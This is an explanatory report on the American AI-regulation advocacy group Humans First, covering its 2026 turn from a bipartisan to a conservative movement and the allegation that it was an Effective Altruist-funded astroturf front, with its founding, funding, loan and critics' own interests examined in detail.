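# Humans First's April 2026 turn from bipartisan to conservative AI advocacy, and the charge that it was astroturf

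## What happened, and who is involved

Humans First is an American advocacy group that campaigns for regulation of artificial intelligence. It went public in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing, each with its own organiser. In April it abandoned that structure and announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", chaired by Amy Kremer, a long-standing ally of President Donald Trump. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a conservative newsletter called The Dossier, had already accused the group of being a front for Effective Altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that devotes much of its effort to the risks of AI. He took the change as proof that he had been right. An authentic movement cannot change its ideology, he wrote, "but you can change the wrapper on a product" (quoted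 in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, May 2026). Kremer told the Examiner that the group changed because left and right worked so differently that the joint project "just wasn't going to work".

The dispute stayed fairly small. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the fullest profile of the group, found the criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. But the critics include people with access to the president, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, and the group's whole strategy depends on the president's party listening to it.

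### The organisations

Oliver Zhang, managing director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and Arunim Agarwal, another CAIS staff member, incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026. The group's first campaign asked politicians to refuse money from "Big AI", which Spitfire News described as a list of 11 companies plus anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. Since the rebrand, the group has put much of its effort into opposing data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

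CAIS, a San Francisco nonprofit whose executive director is Dan Hendrycks, does technical and policy research on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. CAIS lent Humans First its first money but denies that Effective Altruists used the nonprofit to plant the group among conservatives. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, CAIS responded to the charge on X by saying that AI safety would be better off with less influence from Effective Altruism.

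Effective Altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where evidence suggests they will do the most good. Many of them think AI development is moving too fast and have long asked for regulation. EA's members are not all left-wing, though opponents of regulation tend to regard it as a left-wing cause. One contributor to the movement's online forum, in a post titled *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, claimed to be an Effective Altruist, a political conservative and a member of Humans First.

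Much of the movement's money comes through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until recently. Its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported directing over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history. It had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's primary funder, as Transformer discloses. This matters because much of what is public about Humans First comes from a single Transformer profile.

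The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit separate from Humans First, announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of shared principles on AI, on 4 March 2026 (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, to the Progressive Democrats of America. The Verge, in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, also named a teachers' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. Citing The Verge, The Dossier reported that Max Tegmark, one of the institute's leaders, had invited Joe Allen of Humans First to the meetings that produced the declaration.

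The Dossier is Schachtel's publication, and his original accusation appeared there in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. "Astroturf", after the brand of artificial grass, is the American term for an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous public support. Schachtel is also a policy adviser to the group Innovation Council Action, so he takes part in the fight over AI policy as well as writing about it.

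The dispute also involves two categories in US tax law. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group. It may lobby without limit for its purpose and do some electoral work, but gifts to it are generally not deductible. Campaigners often run one of each. CAIS has a 501(c)(4) arm and a political action committee that is now inactive. Humans First stated on its website in March that it had applied for 501(c)(3) status, as Spitfire News noted, and The Dossier reported that Zhang and Agarwal had incorporated a companion lobbying entity two months after the first. Neither an advocacy group nor an ordinary public charity has to publish its donors' names, so outsiders who want to know who funds Humans First depend heavily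 on what the group and its backers choose to tell them.

### The people

Amy Kremer came to politics in 2009 through the Tea Party, a wave of conservative protest against government spending and the Republican establishment. She chaired the group behind its national bus tours and later founded or co-founded several pro-Trump organisations, including Women for Trump. She also helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. She joined Humans First early in 2026 to run its conservative side and became chair of the whole group in April. In The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026), she said her interest in AI came from what social media had become without regulation.

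Joe Allen covered AI for "War Room", Bannon's podcast. His main subject is transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people beyond the limits of human nature, which he regards as a threat to society and an affront to Christian belief. He has never accepted that AI will lead to collective ruin, and he calls those who do "doomers", but he found enough in their warnings to base a movement on them. The Dossier called him a co-founder of Humans First, while the group called him a senior fellow in March. He left the group over the split between left and right.

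Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential run, headed the left coalition. He thought worries about jobs or surveillance need not crowd out worries about runaway AI. He told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that voters raise jobs and surveillance because they feel those worries now. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he said, referring to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. McCoy helped to spin the left coalition out as a separate organisation and has since departed.

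Jeremy Ornstein, a movement strategist at Humans First, was a key organiser in the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign opposed to Trump, from 2018 to 2022. He spoke for the group at its New York meeting in March, where he told NBC News about the help and the loan from CAIS.

In March, David Sacks shared Schachtel's essay on X. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House's "AI czar", Trump's lead adviser on the technology, and his post turned a newsletter article about a group that was a few weeks old into national news. He has since moved to a lesser, advisory role.

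### The sequence of events

- Summer 2025: Allen began talks with Zhang and Hendrycks about creating the group, by his own account to Transformer.
- January 2026: Zhang and Agarwal incorporated it in California.
- Late February: Humans First made its first posts on X and Instagram, sharing a TIME article that profiled Allen.
- March: the group launched publicly and went on tour. Spitfire News counted nine town halls that month up to and including the one in Manhattan, with stops in four Florida cities in the first week.
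- Mid-March: Sacks shared The Dossier's accusation on X while the Manhattan meeting was under way, and Elon Musk echoed him the next morning.
- 8 April: Kremer (2026), in an opinion piece for The Washington Times, called for AI rules that put "America first". The rebrand was still to come.
- About 17 April: Humans First announced that it was now a conservative organisation. The Washington Examiner placed the announcement exactly a month after the March meeting in New York, without giving the day.
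- 18 May: more than 60 Trump allies signed a letter, organised by Humans First, that asked the president to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release.
- June: the group announced simultaneous protests against data centres in more than a dozen cities, as Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, reported for the Daily Wire.
- July: the protests took place as a "National Day of Protest". Local opponents of a planned data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, were among those who joined.
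- 16 September: Kremer appeared on a Fox News podcast as chair of a "conservative A.I. safety group", in the words of Toldi (2026), in *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I*.
- 16 October: Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reported the release of the group's "America First AI Policy" platform. It appears to be the group's latest major public step as of early December 2026.

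### Why conservative support mattered in 2026

Anyone who wanted new federal rules on AI in 2026 had to persuade Republicans, because Trump was president and his party held both chambers of Congress. Democrats did well in the November midterms, in part by opposing data centres, according to DCD's *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), but the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. Both Schachtel and Kremer built on this need to persuade Republicans. He argued that Effective Altruists needed a conservative face because conservatives distrusted Effective Altruist institutions, and she argued that a movement's followers have to trust its leaders. An honest conservative campaign and a disguised one would have had the same reason to recruit someone like Kremer, so the choice of recruit is not evidence for either.

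Disagreement on the right left an opening for conservative AI advocacy. Axios reported in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) that the prevailing view inside the White House in May was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and striking down most state AI laws. Straight Arrow News, in *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*, described the resulting policy as one that blocked states from regulating AI while requiring no federal approval for AI products. Republican voters were much warier, and their views were far closer to Democrats' than on most contested questions in American politics. In a 2025 Pew Research poll that Transformer cited, 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, against 51% of Democrats. Kremer points to an AI Policy Institute poll in which 77% of Republicans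 and 82% of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails.

Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* distinguished two factions of Trump's coalition. Musk, Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and their allies in Congress, such as Senator Ted Cruz, combine libertarian politics with faith in technology. Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson speak for the nationalist populists who have traditionally formed Trump's base (MAGA, from "Make America Great Again"). The two factions had already fallen out over immigration, including visas for skilled Silicon Valley workers. Some populists blamed Sacks personally. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complained that the president's primary AI adviser represented Big Tech, whose interests ran against those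 of the base.

By August, Nicastro (2026) had identified three conservative camps on AI in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. One, which he called the Skeptics, draws on the religious and populist right. Its members fear for workers' jobs, children and local communities, and dislike the concentration of power in a small elite. He listed Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah among those who have voiced these concerns. Kremer's Humans First fits that camp closely and had Republican officeholders to work with from the start. In March, Kremer led a delegation to the Florida House speaker's office to demand a vote on DeSantis's AI bill.

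The White House's approach to AI shifted during the year. By June Trump had signed a pared-back order on AI oversight, which Kremer claimed as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, a summary of Washington Post reporting. Later in the summer Transformer described the administration as more hands-on and willing to put export controls on models it considered dangerous. In September Trump dismissed warnings that humans might lose control of advanced AI as a "hoax". In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, the conservative member of Humans First described a further campaign by Trump, Sacks and the Department of War under the motto "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". That is one partisan's undated account, and other contributors to the same discussion thought it overstated the damage. If it is even roughly right, a link to Effective Altruism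 had become more damaging for a group trying to win over Republicans than it was when Schachtel first alleged one.

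## What The Dossier alleged, and who repeated it

Schachtel's March essay circulated under two titles. The Dossier carries it as *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, but Geoffrey Miller, the conservative Effective Altruist and Humans First member who wrote *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, gave its title as "Built to Deceive" on the day Sacks shared it. The two are evidently the same text, since The Dossier's page contains the exact sentences about the "Bay Area progressives" who fund Effective Altruism that NBC News quoted from the article Sacks shared, and the phrase Sacks took from that article for his own post.

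In the essay, Schachtel wrote of the group's "current rebrand", by which he must have meant something earlier than the turn of April 2026. One of his examples was Allen's new title of senior fellow, which was already in use in March, and he still described a coalition "with bipartisan elements". He seems to have meant a change in how the group presented itself around its launch, weeks before Kremer took over.

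### The argument

Schachtel began from conservatives' distrust of Effective Altruism, which he called the movement's "structural problem". To get its policies past a Republican government, he argued, it needed a vehicle that "didn't look like it came from them". He then tried to show that Humans First was that vehicle. Put in order, his case has six premises:

1. CAIS staff founded the group and its companion lobbying entity. This is a fact that anyone can check in state filings.
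2. Effective Altruist money stands behind CAIS. Schachtel put Coefficient Giving's grants to CAIS at more than $12 million. The sum is checkable. His label for Moskovitz, "leftist billionaire", is an opinion.
3. The founders kept this from the public. They "did not advertise their day jobs", Schachtel wrote, and the group's web page left them out. What the page showed is a matter of fact, but that they meant to deceive is an inference about motive.
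4. The group recruited conservatives for appearance. It certainly recruited them. That it did so to "let the bipartisan optics do the work" is Schachtel's reading of its motive.
5. Ordinary people were largely absent. Schachtel's evidence was the group's Instagram account, which he said had consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations close to Effective Altruism. This is a factual claim, though he did not explain whether he meant the people in the posts or the account's followers.
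6. The aim is censorship. "Safety", Schachtel argued, could mean protecting children one moment and suppressing "politically inconvenient outputs" the next, and institutions without conservatives would write and enforce the rules. Anyone can read the group's proposals. The aim he saw behind them is inferred, and part of the argument is a prediction.

He concluded that Humans First was a front. His own words for it were "vehicle" and "astroturf".

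His article was more nuanced about the conservatives than its headline. He granted that Beck's and Bannon's distrust of AI might be genuine and grounded in years of commentary on Silicon Valley. He wrote that the coalition's architects had not built those views but "harvested them." He also treated Allen as more than a figurehead. Drawing on The Verge, he traced Allen's path to the group through the meetings behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration: a private gathering in Manhattan, then a January conference of about 90 political and civic leaders at a New Orleans Marriott. On his account, sincere conservatives can still serve a disguised campaign, so proof of their sincerity would not refute him.

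Schachtel also wrote, almost in passing, that the founders had been visible at the beginning and "now they operate in the shadows", meaning that they still direct the group. The charge that the group is a "front" depends on this claim, but he cited no document or witness for it.

### How the charge spread

Sacks's post about the essay passed 21 million views, according to NBC News, while the Manhattan meeting under way at the time drew nearly 75 people. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read the essay. Raw Story, which quotes more of the post, reports that Sacks dismissed Humans First as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". Schachtel had used those words about the policy agenda of Effective Altruism in general, but Sacks applied them to a single organisation. Musk shared the post and called the piece "troubling".

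Allen immediately told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and added that any attempt to co-opt him would fail. Schachtel had written that Bannon's promotion of the group led to questions about "shadowy and undisclosed influence operations". Allen countered that it was Schachtel's refusal to believe that left and right could unite over AI that raised such questions. CAIS disowned Effective Altruism. In their replies, neither Allen nor CAIS disputed that CAIS staff had incorporated the group.

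Miller was angrier. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* he called the essay a misrepresentation and urged Effective Altruists to fight back against "senior federal officials smearing our movement", though he had no time that week to write a detailed rebuttal. His background complicates both sides' accounts. Schachtel would have predicted an Effective Altruist inside Humans First, but Miller is also a conservative who had spoken about AI risks at the National Conservatism conference in 2025, before the group existed.

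The accusation continued after the group turned conservative. In June Berrien repeated it in the Daily Wire, adding a discovery by Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a right-wing watchdog on nonprofits, that Humans First used organising software built for progressives. Berrien relied on NBC's March reporting for the group's make-up. The group had dropped the "nonpartisan" label for "America First", but he presented the change in reverse, as a retreat from "America First". Andreessen called Thayer's finding "concerning", according to Transformer. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, claimed that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated, but Transformer said this appeared to be wrong.

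Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that by August conservative outlets were disavowing Humans First, and that the group still faced accusations of being astroturf aligned with the left. An unnamed source told Axios that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. Critics had also pointed to liberals with anti-Trump signs at the July protests. Chris Barron, the group's spokesperson, answered that MAGA had grown by converting people into Republican voters.

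### The larger theory

Sacks had been making a broader version of Schachtel's argument for months before the essay appeared. In November 2025 he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of Effective Altruist billionaires, had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the $1 billion figure Sacks cited to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She estimates that a few donors have spent that much on studying or reducing "existential risk" from AI, meaning the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity. The donors include Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

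Sacks called this "propaganda money". He cited polling as evidence that it had worked, with 83% of respondents in China thinking AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The gap is real, but it is weak evidence that the money worked, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Some of the money also paid for technical research, including work at AI companies. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and saw enormous potential in the technology.

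Weiss-Blatt described the whole ecosystem as "top down" and said it was not a grassroots movement. Schachtel's essay was in effect a case study of that claim. But the claim doesn't show that anyone at CAIS set up a disguised campaign among conservatives, because donors could have spent a billion dollars on AI risk either way.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the America First advocacy group Bull Moose Project, gave a larger number. It found that Effective Altruist donors and people connected with the AI company Anthropic had already deployed $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The group published it in late April, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026), so Schachtel did not have it when he wrote his essay.

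The $5.9 billion covers six years of spending on left-of-centre political causes, nonprofit grants, lobbying and "dark money" (political spending by groups that need not name their donors), although the Washington Examiner introduced it as money for shaping the debate about AI. About two-thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is grants from Coefficient Giving, which funds global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety. Political donations came to $611 million, of which 99.8% went to Democrats. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti rounded the total up to $6 billion and described all of it as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". That description is inaccurate, because the total includes grants for causes that are not left-wing, such as malaria prevention. The total is also no use as a measure of the money behind Humans First.

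The report did make a claim relevant to Schachtel's argument about recruitment. According to the Washington Examiner, it alleged that the movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover" while its staff, donors and policies stayed overwhelmingly Democratic. But hiring Republicans to lobby Republicans is ordinary practice in Washington, and calling it "cover" is again an inference about motive.

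In September senior officials took up the wider charge, and the argument moved well beyond Humans First. After several AI leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department responded with its "Americanism" post on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks revived his phrase about the Doomer Industrial Complex. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported all three. A week later, a memo was circulating in the White House in which a Trump political adviser wrote that Effective Altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a jab at the movement's interest in animal welfare. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) noted that the memo's main target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,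 who denies being an Effective Altruist.

Effective Altruists disagreed about how to respond. Miller thought silence was letting a hostile picture of the movement take hold among millions of people. Others in the discussion that followed *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* thought that answering would only draw more attacks, and one pointed out that visits to the movement's Wikipedia page had risen much less than when FTX collapsed. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, answered publicly in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). He described the movement as tens of thousands of people who had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. His reply answers the memo's caricature of the movement but doesn't address who set up Humans First.

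### The accusers' own interests

Many of the people who spread the charge had a stake in the policies that Humans First was fighting over. Transformer reported in August that Schachtel was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) run by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. It did not say when he took the post, and the date does not appear to be public. The group announced itself at the end of March, about two weeks after the essay came out, so he may well have written the essay first. But the project was older than the announcement, since a political committee with the same website dated from October 2025, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* Schachtel could have been an independent writer who later went to work for people who liked his essay, or he could already have been in touch with them when he wrote it. The essay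 mentions no connection.

Innovation Council Action claimed to have $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Sacks publicly welcomed the group and predicted that it would "play a critical role" for that agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer found no spending by the group in federal or state election records and no advertisements on Meta or Google. A video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesperson said the earlier reports about its spending and structure remained accurate. Innovation Council Action, which is Schachtel's organisation, is covered by the same disclosure rules as Humans First, which he accused of hiding its backers. The public therefore knows no more about who funds his group than about who funds Humans First.

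Sacks and Musk were on the opposite side from Humans First over an executive order on testing powerful AI models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that they and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta led a last-minute push against the order in May, the same week that Humans First published its letter asking for such tests. The order would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they were in favour. Trump backed off, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Musk's company xAI builds models of the kind the order covered.

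Other critics had ties to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's venture capital firm, and planned to follow Sacks's position on regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Zac Moffatt helped found both the network, which he helps run, and Dobson's employer, Targeted Victory. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille, runs the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described that arm at its launch as a way to run issue ads, mainly promoting the industry's preference for federal rather than state rules.

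Leamer was also the expert the New York Post quoted when it reported the Bull Moose figures, as the technology blog Pixel Envy noted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Post did not tell its readers who funded him. Pixel Envy also found that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. Bull Moose does not always side with the technology industry, however. In the same quarter, it applauded the return of an antitrust bill aimed at the largest online platforms.

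Build American AI has run a hidden persuasion campaign of its own. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED, as Pixel Envy recounts, that a marketing agency called SM4 was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message about the threat from Chinese AI. Lorenz found out because SM4 pitched her too. According to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, the agency wanted lifestyle creators with "left-of-center" audiences and supplied sample scripts. It did not disclose who was funding the campaign, so the videos would have looked like the creators' personal opinions. This closely resembles the method Schachtel attributed to Effective Altruists, in which a sponsor the audience distrusts stays hidden and works through a messenger the audience trusts.

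The network's election spending has drawn similar complaints. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one of its affiliates, American Mission, promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" in an advertisement that did not explicitly mention AI. The Campaign Legal Center later alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and a sister committee had routed over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, concealing who ultimately received the money. Birnbaum (2026) covered the filing in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*.

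Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that Leamer's earlier organisation, the Digital First Project, called itself a nonprofit but did not legally exist. Leamer said it was a project of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) founded by a vice president of Targeted Victory. In 2023 American Resolve spent $399,473, of which $344,038 went to Targeted Victory.

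The AI safety side spends heavily on politics too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that backs candidates who favour regulation. The two biggest AI committees had together raised more than $200 million by the summer and spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional races, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

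### How much an interest counts

None of this shows that Schachtel was wrong. People with something to gain from a claim are often the only ones who bother to investigate it. Their interest matters most when readers have to take their word for it. The filing settles that two CAIS employees incorporated Humans First, so that claim doesn't depend on Schachtel's word. Whether the conservatives were there for show, or "safety" was a code word for censorship, is a judgement about what other people were thinking, and there it is fair to consider what Schachtel wanted to be true.

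Schachtel's essay never mentions Kremer, who already led the group's conservative side and was the hardest of its recruits to explain as cover for the left. The omission may reflect Schachtel's own interests, but it may also be innocent, since the group was new and Allen was better known for his views on AI.

Schachtel's argument itself relies on other people's interests. Moskovitz's money is a good reason to examine what CAIS did with it, but it does not prove that anyone's worries about AI are insincere. Kremer uses the same kind of argument against her critics. She told the Washington Examiner that the people writing "grifter stories" about her "are the ones that are the grifters", and said that many people had taken money from big AI companies. The newspaper printed no names. Even if she could supply them, the payments would not show who founded her group.

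Leamer also gave this reply to journalists investigating him. When Transformer asked about his nonprofit, he answered that Transformer's editor and staff had worked for or taken money from Effective Altruist organisations "committed to an ideological crusade". The payments to Targeted Victory were recorded in tax filings, so his answer did not cast doubt on them.

He did have a point about the funding, though. Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and CAIS, which gives Transformer a reason to go easy on Humans First. Transformer's August profile of the group still included some unwelcome facts, such as that Kremer would not reveal the size of the CAIS loan. Those facts deserve more trust because publishing them went against the funder's interest. There is less reason to trust the profile's remark that criticism of the group "isn't widespread", which no filing can confirm and which fits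 poorly with Axios's report that same month of conservative outlets disavowing the group.

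## Was it a front group? Founders, money and control

A front group presents itself as independent while an undisclosed sponsor directs it. CAIS clearly sponsored Humans First at the start. The group did little to advertise this, though its organisers acknowledged it when reporters asked. There is little evidence that CAIS has continued to direct the group since its launch, and The Dossier's essay added almost none.

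### Fronts and their lookalikes

Some of the best-documented front groups come from the tobacco industry. *Corporate practices and health*, an academic study of how companies influence health policy, gives the example of the National Smokers' Alliance. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller developed the group for the cigarette company Philip Morris, though it looked like smokers defending their own rights.

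A front group's backers can fund it indirectly. *New image, same tactics*, a paper on the promotion of vaping, describes how tobacco companies in Australia pass funds through several channels so that outsiders lose track of the money. In one example, a retailers' association paid a public relations firm 250,000 Australian dollars to lobby for legal nicotine e-cigarettes, and the same firm had contracts with Philip Morris International. A long chain between a donor and a campaign is therefore a fair reason for suspicion, and the chain from Moskovitz to Humans First has several links.

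Some definitions are looser. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* counts as a front any group that tobacco companies create or fund, and says the ties are "usually hidden or minimized". It does not require the sponsor to keep directing the group. The case against Humans First is much stronger on that definition, but so is the case against any charity that leaves a large donor off its website. The stricter definition is closer to what people object to in a front, which is hearing from the sponsor when they think they are hearing an independent voice. If a group makes its own decisions, the opinions its audience hears are the group's own, even if the audience is mistaken about who first funded it.

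Several legitimate arrangements look like fronts from outside. In incubation, an existing organisation uses its own staff, money or advice to start a new one, which it intends to become independent. Effective Altruists do this openly and often. The London charity Charity Entrepreneurship, for example, runs a programme for founding new charities. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which campaigns against lead paint, publicly credits that programme with its start. In another arrangement, a grantee takes a funder's money but runs itself, as Transformer does with money from Coefficient Giving.

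*The Policy Dystopia Model*, an analysis of tobacco companies' politics, treats recruiting allies and fabricating groups as separate techniques. It includes more than 50 cases in which companies recruited organisations with no business interest in tobacco by appealing to causes those organisations already cared about, such as personal freedom or fair taxes. Schachtel's complaint that Effective Altruists "harvested" conservatives' views describes recruiting allies in this way rather than fabricating a group.

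Whether a group is a front can also change over time. CAIS could have run Humans First in January 2026 and had no say in it by May, so evidence about the founding does little to show who was in charge later.

### The founding

By his own account, Joe Allen was closely involved in starting the group. He had been a concert rigger and a technology writer before he joined Bannon's "War Room". According to Transformer, by May 2025 he was summarising his beliefs about AI as "Humans First", and at about that time he began thinking about how to reach both the programme's audience and disaffected liberals. He met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of CAIS that year, and they began discussing a new organisation in the summer. If his account is right, the name and part of the idea came from a conservative before CAIS was involved. But Allen has an interest in not looking like someone else's recruit, and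 CAIS did not respond to Transformer's questions.

CAIS supplied the legal and practical work. Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a special project associate at CAIS, filed the incorporation papers in January 2026. Filing them did not make either person an owner, because nonprofits have no owners. Legal control belongs to the board of directors, and neither Transformer nor The Dossier reported who sat on it.

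The Dossier reported that a companion lobbying entity was set up two months after the first incorporation, which would be March, when organisers were describing Humans First as independent of CAIS. Schachtel did not name the entity or reproduce its filing, and Transformer's account of the founding mentions only one incorporation. If Schachtel had the date right, two CAIS employees were still setting up legal entities for Humans First around its public launch, which is the best evidence in his essay that their involvement continued.

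California requires a new nonprofit corporation to file a statement naming its chief executive, secretary and chief financial officer within 90 days. Both bodies' statements should have been on file by the end of June. These public records would show whether CAIS staff still held office when they were filed, which can't be determined from the names on the original papers.

CAIS also helped choose Amy Kremer. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs another AI safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that members of CAIS had asked him and others to suggest a leader for the conservative half of Humans First. He recommended Kremer at the start of the year, and said he valued her ability to inspire people to act and to deliver a message in the media. She had already met Allen in December, and the group said that Tom Gaitens, one of its advisers, also helped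 recruit her.

So CAIS staff had decided that the group would have a conservative half before they knew who would lead it. Schachtel would call that casting, but anyone who wants a coalition of left and right has to look for people on both sides, and Steinhauser's reasons for suggesting Kremer were about her skill as an organiser. Steinhauser's account still shows that CAIS was making important decisions for Humans First at the turn of the year.

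### Coefficient Giving's grants to CAIS

Moskovitz's money reached CAIS through Good Ventures, the foundation through which he and his wife, Cari Tuna, give. Good Ventures gives largely on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy at the time of the CAIS grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) describes the first grant to CAIS and lists three more.

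| Award | Purpose | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | General support | $5,160,000 | $5,160,000 |
| February 2023 | Philosophy fellowship, research workshop and competition prizes | $1,433,000 | $6,593,000 |
| April 2023 | General support | $4,025,729 | $10,618,729 |
| October 2023 | "Exit grant" for general support | $1,866,559 | $12,485,288 |

These awards explain why published totals differ. Transformer's figure of more than $10.5 million by early 2024 matches the first three grants and evidently leaves out the fourth, which Open Philanthropy had made by then. Schachtel's figure in The Dossier, "more than $12 million," is more complete and matches all four.

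Tax records match the two largest awards, from November 2022 and April 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles grants from tax filings, shows that Good Ventures gave CAIS $9,185,729 in 2023, exactly the sum of the two.

The last grant matters most to the argument about Humans First. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) states that the money would cover about one year of CAIS's operations. Funders give exit grants to organisations they intend to stop supporting, so that those organisations have time to find other donors. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support. If CAIS spent the money on schedule, the grant would have run out by about the end of 2024, more than a year before Humans First existed.

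Open Philanthropy's list of grants to CAIS, as of August 2025, showed none after the exit grant. A later award is possible, but Schachtel was looking for Moskovitz's money in March 2026 and had every reason to report the largest total he could find. The four known grants are enough to explain his figure.

The record therefore doesn't support the simplest version of the charge, that Moskovitz paid for Humans First through CAIS. He was by far the largest known donor to CAIS, but the grantmaker he funds had decided to stop supporting it more than two years before it created Humans First. The Washington Examiner blurred this when it wrote that Humans First grew out of a CAIS project and that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy. Readers could easily take "its" to mean Humans First, but every grant on record went to CAIS.

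### The loan

Ornstein told NBC News in March that Humans First would repay CAIS's loan with donations from people who cared about safe and beneficial AI. By August the group had repaid none of the loan, according to Transformer. Kremer said she would speed up fundraising to pay it off over the following months but would not say how much the group owed.

The interest rate, the repayment date and any conditions that CAIS attached to the loan are not public either. These terms matter to the question of control because a lender who can demand repayment at any time has much more power over a young organisation with little income than one who has agreed to wait five years. If CAIS eventually writes off the loan, the money will in effect have been a gift.

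It is also unclear who else funds the group. Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about other funders. Kremer told the Examiner in May that she was "out there raising money right now", but named no donors.

Kremer said of Moskovitz, "We have not taken any money from him." Nothing on record contradicts that as a statement about direct gifts, but it doesn't settle whether some of his money reached the group through CAIS, and probably nothing could. Three of his four grants to CAIS were for general support, so CAIS could spend them on whatever it liked, and they went into the same accounts as everyone else's donations. The money CAIS lent to Humans First from that pool can't be attributed to any particular donor. His grants also helped CAIS grow into an organisation that could afford to start another one, so he contributed indirectly to the group's origins either way.

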